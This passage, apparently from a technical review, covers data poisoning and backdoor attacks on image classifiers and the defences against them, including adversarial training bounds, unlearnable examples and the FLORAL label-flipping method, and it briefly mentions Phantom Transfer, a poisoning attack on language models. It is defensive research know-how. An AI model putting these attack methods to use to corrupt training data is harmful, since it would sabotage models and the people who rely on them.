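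A larger test by Yang and colleagues supports the method. They used 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 8/255. Gradient matching succeeded 25 times without a defence and never against training with simulated poisons at s = 0.75, so its true success rate against this defence is unlikely to exceed about 3%. These poisons were weaker than those in the workshop paper's comparison, which changed pixel values by up to 16/255.

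### Other defences against feature collision

The longer paper compares defences against feature collision, which succeeded in every trial against an undefended network.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Random noise | 90% | 90.45% |

The attack success rates of 10% and 5% correspond to two trials and one trial out of 20, a difference too small to show that ordinary adversarial training protects better. The difference in clean accuracy, almost 11 points, is much clearer. Random noise kept the highest clean accuracy but stopped the attack in only two of the 20 trials.

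In this comparison, however, two filters protected as well as training on simulated poisons did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A developer who expected only feature collision would have little reason to use the new method. Feature-collision poisons have features that don't fit their labels, which is the kind of irregularity that many filters are designed to detect.

Filters do worse when the victim trains from scratch. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues report that gradient matching still succeeded in 95% of trials after filtering with spectral signatures and in 90% after deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Activation clustering reduced the rate to 30%. Geiping and colleagues also found that training on simulated poisons was much more effective than filtering in this setting, even though they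 gave the filters the exact number of poisons.

### The split probability

A higher s makes the simulated attack stronger because it uses more poisoned images against fewer targets. Two later papers measured its effect on gradient matching with perturbations of up to 16/255. Yang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, and Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman trained for 80 in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022).

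| Split probability s | Attack success, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy, 40 epochs | Attack success, 80 epochs | Clean accuracy, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 92.01% | 75% | 93.50% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 91.21% | 15% | 93.27% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 90.58% | 10% | 92.83% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 87.97% | 0% | 91.29% |

In both tests, more simulated poison increased protection and lowered clean accuracy. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the second is not a fully independent check of the first.

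The results for s = 0.5 and s = 0.75 differed by two successful attacks out of 20, and by one out of 100 in the larger test with weaker poisons. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points in the shorter training runs and 1.5 in the longer ones, so 0.5 looks like the better choice unless a single successful attack would be disastrous.

### The optimised patch

A defender against backdoors has to guess what the trigger looks like. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* compares two ways of making simulated patches. One optimises each patch with five gradient steps of size 0.01. The other cuts patches out of other training images and pastes them in without optimisation. The real triggers were a patch of random noise and a logo.

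| Simulated patch | Training time | Attack success, noise trigger | Attack success, logo trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised with gradients | 6 hours | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Cut from other images | 17 minutes | about 26% | about 26% |

The optimised patch took about 21 times as long and left the backdoor two to three times as effective. The gaps of 37 and 54 points are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors for patch triggers in the workshop paper were below five points.

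This is strong evidence that making the training attack stronger does not always improve the defence. Against attacks on test inputs, PGD training did protect better than FGSM training, and FGSM training better than noise, but in that setting the attacker uses the same gradients as the defender. An attacker who uses a logo as a trigger does not choose it using the network's gradients, so patches that exploit the network's current weaknesses may look nothing like it. Patches cut from photographs contain many colours, edges and textures. A network trained on images of every class with these patches added can learn that a small foreign rectangle carries no information about the label.

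The optimisation may also have been too weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, five steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale, so the final patch would still look much like the initial one. A longer search might protect better, but it would lengthen training, which already took six hours.

This is consistent with the comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which adversarial perturbations worked better than random ones of the same type, for example when both displaced pixels. In the patch experiment, the patches also differed in content, which seems to have mattered more than the use of gradients.

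### Mixup, cutout and CutMix as simple simulated attacks

Cutting patches from other images is similar to CutMix. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* treats CutMix, mixup and cutout (which blanks out a random part of an image) as special cases of simulated poisoning, where the simulated attack follows a fixed random rule instead of searching for harmful perturbations.

Cutout simulates a backdoor whose patch is plain black, and CutMix simulates one whose patch comes from another photograph. Mixup simulates watermarking, a kind of poisoning in which the attacker faintly superimposes the target on training images.

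Only cutout treats labels the same way as simulated poisoning. If a piece of a truck covers a quarter of a bird picture, CutMix trains the network to predict 75% "bird" and 25% "truck". In simulated poisoning, the label remains "bird", so the network learns to ignore the patch.

If augmentation works by simulating poisons, each kind should work best against attacks that resemble it. Borgnia and colleagues tested this with 4-by-4-pixel patches on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the images in the target class had the patch, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time without a defence, 23.9% with mixup and 7.0% with CutMix. When every image in the class had the patch, the rates were 98.3%, 99.8% and 14.1%. In the second case, CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%, because the network could no longer recognise the class by the patch alone.

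The ranking was different for gradient matching, which perturbs the whole image. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues report these results from 20 trials. An adaptive attacker prepares the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's network.

| Augmentation | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
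|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.64% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| Worst of four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) similarly concludes from experiments with patch triggers that augmentation helps only if the transformed images resemble the trigger. Cutout with a 3-by-3-pixel square reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 28%, but reduced the rate for a Trojan patch only to 50%. With Mixup, the rates were 68% for BadNets and 96% for Trojan.

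The last row of the table describes MaxUp, which tries several augmentations and trains on the one with the highest loss. It searches for a harmful change without using gradients to alter the image. This small search made cutout much more effective, even against the adaptive attacker, but lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. Searching can therefore help, so the failure of the optimised patch does not mean that random perturbations are always better.

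### Attackers who know the defence

Four-way mixup looked almost perfect until attackers adapted to it. Geiping and colleagues also tested training on simulated poisons against adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and plan for it. They found that the attacker does best by training a stand-in network with exactly the same defence and settings, then making the poisons on that network, because this gives a better estimate of the gradients or features that the poisons have to match. The workshop paper's results are for adaptive attacks wherever possible, including the 0% for gradient matching.

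They also ran the defence's algorithm while the attacker optimised the poisons. This weakened the attack because the additional perturbations obscured the gradients the attacker needed. In the tests where the victim trained only the last layer, the attacker knew the defended network exactly, which may be why several attacks still worked.

These tests are more informative than the adaptive attack that Gao and colleagues tried, because the attacks here were very effective without the defence, while theirs worked less than half the time even on ordinary networks. But the attacker still used a known attack, though prepared on a better network. An attacker who invented a new one could look for poisons unlike those the defender simulates, and the patch experiment shows how much protection can depend on the simulated poisons resembling the real ones.

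Later tests do not settle the question. Yang and colleagues used published sets of gradient-matching poisons in their main comparison, so the attacker had not adapted them to simulated-poison training.

### Faster defences

The main objection to the method has been the computation it requires. Yang and colleagues found that training on Tiny-ImageNet took seven hours with simulated poisons at s = 0.5, compared with one hour for ordinary training. The defence stopped all the bullseye polytope attacks, which had succeeded in four of ten cases without it, but clean accuracy fell from 61.80% to 53.54%.

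Their own method, EPIC, stopped the same attacks in about one hour and kept clean accuracy at 57.50%. EPIC groups the images of each class by their gradients and repeatedly drops those that end up alone. The idea comes from the observation that about 8% of the gradient matching poisons were enough to make the attack succeed when the victim trained from scratch. These poisons had gradients unlike those of other images in their class.

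Liu and colleagues returned to using random noise. For each image, their method finds the largest perturbation that hardly changes the network's output, then adds new random noise in every epoch. Gradient matching failed against it in all 20 trials, and clean accuracy was 91.52%. Training took 37 minutes. Simulated poisons with s = 0.75 also prevented every attack, with 91.29% clean accuracy, but training took four and a half hours. Against ordinary adversarial training, the attack succeeded 60% of the time. The clean accuracy of 92.03% in that case suggests that Liu and colleagues used a small perturbation budget.

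Random noise alone did almost as well. With each pixel value changed by a random amount of up to 32/255, the attack never succeeded and clean accuracy was 91.61%. Noise left a 90% success rate in the feature-collision test, but that was a different attack and the amount of noise may also have differed. Liu and colleagues found that slightly perturbing a gradient-matching poison strongly changes a network's output, so noise can easily destroy the poison's effect. Even with their full method, the bullseye polytope attack had a 35% success rate when the victim trained only the last layer, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.13% to 79.35%.

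Geiping and colleagues also tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, using Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients. The attack succeeded 21.5% of the time without adaptation and about 31% of the time with it, a difference within the margin of error.

In October 2026, Han, Atefi and colleagues, in *SAGE*, tested newer filters on feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, but did not compare them with training on simulated poisons. SAGE needs images that an expert has already checked, by default 20 clean ones and two poisons, and removes images that resemble the known poisons more than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and limited the attacks to at most one success in 20 trials. The two confirmed poisons may be hard to obtain, since professional inspectors in an earlier study missed over 86% of poisons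 of this kind.

In the same comparison, EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set but caught fewer than 60 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons.

Some of these figures are hard to explain by filtering alone. In one gradient-matching test, deep k-NN removed only about 225 of the 50,000 images, including 39 poisons. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Losing so few images should hardly affect clean accuracy, so the defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones, which could also have weakened the attack. Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 75% after deep k-NN, much closer to the 90% that Borgnia and colleagues found.

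Some poisons may also be impossible to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend that developers also examine the model's internals and audit it after training.

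## Correctly labelled but perturbed training data

Gradient matching and feature collision slightly perturb correctly labelled training images to make a network misclassify one chosen image. Availability attacks instead lower the network's accuracy on all clean images, usually by perturbing every training image too slightly for a person to notice and leaving the labels unchanged. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved that adversarial training limits the damage if its perturbation budget is at least as large as the attacker's.

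They call these delusive attacks. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "unlearnable examples" as another name, which comes from using the perturbations for protection. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) explains that people can perturb their photographs before publishing them, so that a company collecting pictures without permission can't train a useful model on them. Adversarial training is then a way to break the protection. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same methods could sabotage public datasets. The mathematics is the same for both uses, so in this section the attacker is whoever alters the data and the defender is whoever trains on it.

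### A bound on the error on clean data

Suppose the attacker turns each clean image x into a poisoned image x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε and keeps its label y. Let D be the distribution of clean examples and D̂ the distribution of poisoned ones. The natural risk of a classifier f is its average loss on clean examples:

R_nat(f, D) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Its adversarial risk on the poisoned data is the average loss after the worst change within the same budget:

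R_adv(f, D̂) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y) ]

Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues states that, for every classifier f,

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂)

A defender who makes the adversarial risk on the poisoned data small therefore also makes the loss on clean data small, without seeing any clean images.

To prove this, take any image. The change δ = x − x̂ turns its poisoned version back into the clean one. The size of this change is at most ε, so it is one of the changes the training attack may make, and the worst allowed change does at least as much harm:

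L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y)

Averaging both sides over the data gives the theorem. Tao and colleagues state the condition as an ∞-Wasserstein distance of at most ε between the two distributions. In practice, this means one can pair every clean example with a poisoned one that has the same label and lies within ε of it.

The inequality holds for any measure of distance and any attack within the budget, so an adaptive attacker can't break it. But it does not guarantee that the adversarial risk will be low. With the 54% adversarial error of Mądry and colleagues' network, it would guarantee a defender only 46% clean accuracy, although the real figure could be much higher. The theorem also concerns the whole distribution, so a low loss on the training images is not enough. PGD may also miss the worst change and so underestimate the risk.

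### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires each example to have the same label before and after perturbation. The theorem's distance measure places an example with a false label infinitely far from the original, so no finite perturbation budget covers it.

A bright patch violates the theorem's distance condition, since the clean image lies outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the patched one. A budget of 255/255 would include the clean image but would also let the attack turn any image into any other. The theorem also bounds only the error on clean images. A network with a backdoor can classify nearly all of those correctly, so the theorem is consistent with the sticker attacks of Weng and colleagues.

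A defender who knows which part of an image is misleading can choose a better set of allowed perturbations for adversarial training. Tao and colleagues tested this on images that show a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. A network with standard training on these images learns the digit and ignores the photograph. When the test images had random digits, it was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Adversarial training that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave 51.6%. When the training attack could change the digit in any way but could not change the photograph, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

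### A worked example

Tao and colleagues adapt the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues to explain how the defence works. Each label y is +1 or −1. The strong feature now also follows a normal distribution, with mean y. The d weak features still have mean ηy, and every feature has standard deviation σ. For example, σ could be 1, η could be 0.01 and d could be 10,000.

The best classifier for clean data multiplies each feature by its mean for class +1, sums the results and outputs the sign of the total. For a +1 example, this sum has a mean of 1 + 10,000 × 0.01² = 2 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 10,000 × 0.01²) = √2. The classifier's accuracy is therefore Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Using the strong feature alone would give an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%.

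If the attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η = 0.02 against the label, its mean changes from 0.01y to −0.01y, and standard training learns a weight of −0.01 for it. The classifier is correct on 92.1% of poisoned examples, so testing it on held-out poisoned data would not reveal the problem. On clean +1 examples, however, its mean score is 1 − 1 = 0 and its accuracy is 50%.

In adversarial training with the same budget, the training attack can make a weak feature point to either class, so the best robust linear classifier ignores the weak features. The strong feature gives it 84.1% accuracy on clean data. Its error on attacked poisoned data is 1 − Φ(0.98) = 16.4%, which is above its clean error of 15.9%, as the theorem requires.

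The attacker can also shift the weak features towards the label, which raises their mean to 0.03y. Standard training then gives them three times the best weight for clean data. On clean +1 examples, the score has a mean of 1 + 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 4 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 10,000 × 0.03²) = √10, so accuracy is Φ(4/√10) = 89.7%. In adversarial training, the training perturbation reduces every mean by 0.02, to 0.98 and 0.01, which are almost the clean values. With these weights, accuracy is Φ(1.98/1.40) = 92.1%.

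| Weak features in the training data | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Shifted against the label | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Shifted towards the label | 89.7% | 92.1% |

The shift against the label does more damage when there are more weak features. With 40,000 of them, the best classifier for clean data would reach 98.7% accuracy, while standard training on the poisoned data would give 9.0% and adversarial training 84.1%.

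### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues then tested six attacks with a budget of 8/255 on a ResNet-18 network. Two of them correspond to the two shifts in the example. Adversarial perturbations make an image resemble a particular wrong class to an ordinary network, and helpful perturbations make its true class easier to recognise. Two more attacks are universal versions of these, which add a single pattern to all images of a class. The fifth gives each class a random pattern, and the sixth, an older method called L2C, trains a separate network to generate the perturbations.

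The table gives clean accuracy. Random noise and PGD training used the same budget as the attacks.

| Training data | Standard training | Random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Helpful perturbations | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Universal adversarial perturbations | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
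| Universal helpful perturbations | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the ordinary network learned nothing useful from images with universal adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests why adversarial perturbations are so damaging. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog to resemble a cat, the network learns to connect cat features with the label "dog", and then misclassifies real cats. In the paper's experiments, the network trained on perturbed images fitted them almost perfectly but did as badly on their original versions as on new images.

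PGD training brought accuracy back to within 2.4 points of its level on clean data. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by 9.4 points, a usual effect of adversarial training. Friendly adversarial training, which starts with weaker attacks, lost less, with an accuracy of 87.43% on clean data and between 84.22% and 88.98% on the poisoned sets. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between attacks may be due to chance. Random noise hardly helped, except against the random patterns, because it rarely comes near the one change that would undo the poison.

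The defence matters because some of these attacks are easy to carry out. Poisoning CIFAR-10 with the random patterns took about six seconds and did more damage than L2C, which needed more than five days of computation.

### Choosing the budget

If the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, some clean images may lie outside the balls around their poisoned versions, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the defender's budget is larger, the inequality still holds, but the adversarial risk rises with the budget, so the bound becomes looser and the network may lose accuracy with no benefit.

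When the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues found that the defender's best budget was always smaller. It was about 0.4 for the universal perturbations made with a network, 0.25 for those that varied by image and 0.1 for the random patterns. Larger budgets slightly reduced accuracy. Matching the attacker's budget is enough for the guarantee, but a smaller one can work. Gao and colleagues also removed the faint overlay with a budget well below its strength.

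### Noise prepared for adversarial training

An attacker who expects adversarial training can plan for it. Fu and colleagues started from error-minimising noise, the method for which the term "unlearnable examples" was coined. Most attacks in training raise the loss, but this noise lowers it. The attacker trains a network and adjusts the noise until the images are very easy to classify, so the victim's network learns little else from them. Adversarial training undoes this effect by raising the loss again.

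Fu and colleagues therefore included adversarial training in the attacker's preparations:

min over θ of E[ min over ‖δᵘ‖ ≤ ρᵘ of max over ‖δᵃ‖ ≤ ρᵃ of L(θ, x + δᵘ + δᵃ, y) ]

Here δᵘ is the noise the attacker adds, and δᵃ is the perturbation the attacker expects the defender to use. The attacker looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the defender's perturbation. This works only if ρᵘ is larger than ρᵃ, because otherwise the defender could choose δᵃ = −δᵘ and recover the clean image, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

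On CIFAR-10, the robust noise was limited to 8/255 and designed for a training budget of 4/255. Adversarial training at that budget reached a clean accuracy of 48.16% with this noise, compared with 88.62% with ordinary error-minimising noise and 89.51% with clean data. At a training budget of 2/255, accuracy with the robust noise was 30.69%. However, accuracy at 4/255 returned to 89.41% when the attacker did not allow for the usual random flips and crops. The noise also barely affected DenseNet-121, one of the five network designs, which reached 81.48% with it and 83.27% without.

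These results are consistent with Theorem 1, because the defender's budget was at most half the attacker's. But they mean that a defender who chooses a small budget to preserve clean accuracy may lose far more accuracy than this saves if the attacker has prepared for it.

The attack also needs control of nearly the whole dataset. When Fu and colleagues added the robust noise to only 80% of the images, adversarial training at 2/255 gave 82.98% accuracy, compared with 83.37% from training on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed images had contributed nothing, which is enough for someone protecting their own photographs but achieves little for a saboteur. At a training budget of 4/255, the protection failed as well, since including the perturbed images raised accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%.

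### Lowering robustness instead of accuracy

Theorem 1 applies to accuracy on clean images, but many developers use adversarial training to make models accurate under attack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed that poisoned data can remove that robustness. They call the method a stability attack.

In the worked example, suppose the attacker shifts every feature by 0.02 towards the label. The mean rises from 1 to 1.02 for the strong feature and from 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. A training attack with the same budget subtracts 0.02 from each, which restores the original means. Adversarial training therefore produces the same classifier as standard training on clean data, with 92.1% clean accuracy but only 49.4% accuracy when an attacker can change test inputs by 0.02. A defender who measured adversarial accuracy on held-out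 poisoned examples would get a reassuring 92.1%.

A training budget of ε + η = 0.03 would reduce the mean of the weak features to zero. The classifier would then use only the strong feature and reach 84.1% clean and 83.6% adversarial accuracy. With any smaller budget in this example, the classifier still depends on the weak features.

For data in general, an adversarial training budget of 2ε suffices. The poisoned image and the attacked test image are each within ε of the clean image, so they are at most 2ε apart, which is within the training budget.

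On CIFAR-10, the attacker added helpful perturbations of up to 8/255, made with a slightly robust network. The table gives the accuracy of PGD-trained networks, with AutoAttack at 8/255 as the test attack.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

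The poison raised clean accuracy by almost six points but lowered adversarial accuracy by more than eleven. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think that training had gone unusually well. This effect may explain why, in the 2021 experiments, models trained with PGD had slightly higher clean accuracy with some poisons than without.

Tao and colleagues recommend a budget of 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's, but a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget, and finding a good value by trial takes many training runs. Adding random noise to PGD training at 8/255 raised adversarial accuracy by less than a point. Clean data helped more, raising accuracy against 20-step PGD from 37.61% to 43.66% when a fifth of the images were unaltered. An entirely clean dataset gave 50.63%.

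### Lower accuracy at equal budgets

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that poisons can substantially reduce the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks even when the defender's budget equals the attacker's. Researchers had believed that a defender's budget at least that large would prevent most of the loss. The attack creates "entangled features" by perturbing the training images so that the features of different classes overlap. With both budgets at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 13.31 points, seven times the loss caused by earlier attacks. Discarding 83% of the training data would have reduced accuracy by the same amount.

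This does not contradict Theorem 1 either, because the theorem allows the clean error to be as high as the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. When classes overlap, the balls around their images are harder for a network to separate, so this risk rises and the guarantee weakens. Earlier results had made it easy to assume that the risk would be about as low as on clean data.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, compared such attacks over a range of training budgets and added their own, MI-UE. It makes the features of all images in a class nearly identical, so that a network trained on them learns little about how real images of the class vary. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for every poison.

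| Poison | Standard training | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 6/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Entangled features | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

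Robust noise stopped working once the perturbation budget used in training rose above half the attacker's. Entangled features lowered accuracy by 9.4 points when the two budgets were equal, a smaller drop than Wen and colleagues had measured, and hardly affected standard training. Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as ineffective against small training budgets, but in their table it still lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points at those budgets.

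MI-UE combines the two strengths. It lowered accuracy by 42 points when the defender trained with a budget of 6/255, and by 14.5 points when the defender's budget equalled the attacker's. Even so, a defender facing MI-UE would do better with the full 8/255 than with a smaller budget, as Theorem 1 suggests.

Another recent attack is probably weaker than its reported results suggest. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training, 21.5% lower than after training on the original examples. If these are percentage points, the original data gave 96%, which is typical of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap would then be the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training rather than an effect of the poison.

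### Leaving the ball

The most damaging new attack avoids the condition on distance. Wang and colleagues combine a pixel pattern of up to 8/255 with a tint, a fixed amount added to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class. They choose the tint with measures of visual similarity instead of a strict limit on pixel values. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on this data reached 24.96% clean accuracy, compared with 32.43% to 84.72% for 12 earlier attacks.

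Most of the attack's effect comes from the tint. In a simpler version of the attack, adversarial training reached 78.91% accuracy against the pixel pattern alone, but only 42.47% against the tint alone. The adversarial training in these tests may have been rather weak, since it reached only 69.72% on ordinary error-minimising noise, compared with the 84.57% that Zhu and colleagues measured at 8/255. *DiffUE* (2026) moves still further from pixel budgets by using an image generator to change a picture's content while keeping it natural-looking. It reports more resistance to countermeasures than existing methods.

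Defenders can also change images by more than the perturbation ball allows, often with less computation than adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues found that a defence based on simple image compression restored accuracy to more than 80% against every poison they tested. Against MI-UE it gave 81.35%, almost 11 points more than PGD training at 8/255, without searching for harmful perturbations. Cleaning the images with a generative model gave 86.18%.

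JPEG compression did little against Wang and colleagues' tint, leaving accuracy at 28.88%. But subtracting an image's average red, green and blue values removes any constant tint, and accuracy rose to 67.97% when Wang and colleagues normalised each image's colours before compressing it.

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) uses gradients to search up to 18 ordinary image transformations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, for combinations that raise the loss of a network trained on the poisoned data. A penalty keeps the images recognisable. On error-minimising noise, this gave 80.0% clean accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same transformations. PGD training did at least as well in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so the new method is not clearly better than it against that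 poison. The learned combinations also transferred poorly, and random choices worked better on two of the poisons that the search had not used.

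## Training against flipped labels: the FLORAL method

Tao and colleagues' bound holds only if every training example keeps its true label. If a review praises a film but is labeled "negative", no small change to the text would make that label right. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) therefore propose FLORAL, in which the attack used during training changes labels instead of inputs. They believe it is the first adversarial training method designed for label poisoning.

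### Ordinary adversarial training on false labels

Training with PGD-perturbed inputs gives some protection against false labels because it makes them harder to memorise. To memorise one, the network has to give the wrong answer throughout the ball around the image. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD training failed to converge when all the labels were random, but TRADES still fitted nearly all of them. Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise false labels over whole balls, but whether they do depends on the training method.

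*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) likewise finds that adversarial training avoids memorising some false labels, and links this to the loss of clean accuracy. A normally trained network correctly classified 99.98% of its training images and 95.25% of the test images. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lowered these figures to 86.03% and 81.62%.

PGD might also help find false labels. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the finding that the number of PGD steps needed to fool a network on an example is a good measure of the example's robustness. A mislabelled example surrounded by examples of its true class should need few steps.

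False labels can be useful in adversarial training. In *NoiLin*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) suggest adding some even when the training set has none. FLORAL also adds false labels, but to the examples whose labels most affect the model.

### Support vector machines and dual variables

To find those examples, FLORAL uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier for two classes with the labels +1 and −1. If a straight line can separate the classes, the SVM chooses the line with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. The points on the edge of the strip, called support vectors, determine the line, and removing any other point would not move it.

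Each training point xᵢ has a dual variable λᵢ, which measures its influence on the boundary. This variable is zero for points outside the strip and positive for support vectors. When the classes overlap, the SVM allows some points inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, and their dual variables reach an upper limit, C. A larger C makes the SVM fit the training points more closely.

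A new point x gets the label

f(x) = sign( Σ λⱼyⱼk(x, xⱼ) + b )

The kernel k measures how similar two points are, and b is a constant. Bal and colleagues use k(x, xⱼ) = exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each support vector shifts the prediction towards its own label by an amount that depends on λⱼ and on its distance from x, which allows the boundary to curve.

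Training looks for the dual variables that minimise

½ Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ λᵢ

with every λᵢ between 0 and C and Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0. The last condition gives the two classes the same total weight.

### Why not a plain min-max problem?

Bal and colleagues have three objections to the most direct way of adapting adversarial training, which is to let the attack make the k label flips that raise the loss most, then train the model to reduce that loss.

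The attacker wants to cause errors, but the loss is only a substitute for them. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), where the score is the quantity inside "sign" in the formula for f. This loss is an upper bound on the classification error, so raising it does not necessarily raise the error.

The attack would also choose the wrong points. If the SVM correctly classifies a point with a score of 5, flipping its label produces a loss of 6, compared with only 1.5 for a point with a score of 0.5. The attack would therefore flip the points farthest from the boundary, where false labels are easy to spot and an SVM that tolerates some errors is fairly robust to them. Bal and colleagues argue that flipping the labels of support vectors would do more damage.

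Finally, even an attack aimed at the margin would have too many combinations to search, because there are about 10⁴² ways to choose 25 labels out of 500.

FLORAL instead uses different objectives for the attack and the model. The attack flips the k labels with the largest dual variables, which requires only sorting a list. Training then minimises the SVM objective on the flipped labels. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player, here the model, moves first and the other responds.

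### One round on six points

The attack randomly picks k of the B points with the largest dual variables and flips their labels. Bal and colleagues add this randomness partly to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. In the main experiments, B was twice k.

Suppose six points lie on a line, with negative positions labelled −1 and positive positions labelled +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the kernel is the product of two positions, C = 1, the step size is 0.1, k = 1 and B = 2. A round partway through training could look like this.

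| Position | Label | λ | Label after the flip | Gradient | λ after the step | λ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0.1 | −1 | 2.6 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | +1 | −2.2 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.6 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.2 | +1 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2.6 | −0.26 | 0 |

1. Rank the points by λ. The top two are at 1 and −1.
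2. Pick one of them at random, say the point at −1, and flip its label to +1.
3. Compute the gradient. With this kernel, it is (label × position × S) − 1 for each point, where S is the sum of λ × label × position over all six points. After the flip, S = 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.2, so the gradient for the flipped point is −1.2 − 1 = −2.2.
4. Subtract 0.1 times the gradient from each λ. The flipped point rises from 0.5 to 0.72 because the model now has to work harder to fit it.
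5. Project the result onto the nearest allowed values. Here this means adding 0.35 to the points labelled −1, subtracting 0.35 from those labelled +1 and setting anything below 0 to 0. Each class then has a total weight of 0.60.

In the next round, the attack starts again from the original labels but uses the new ranking, so the candidates are the points at −2 and −1. The largest dual variable has fallen from 0.6 to 0.41. Repeating this over many rounds is meant to make the boundary depend less on any single label.

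### What the stability theorem promises
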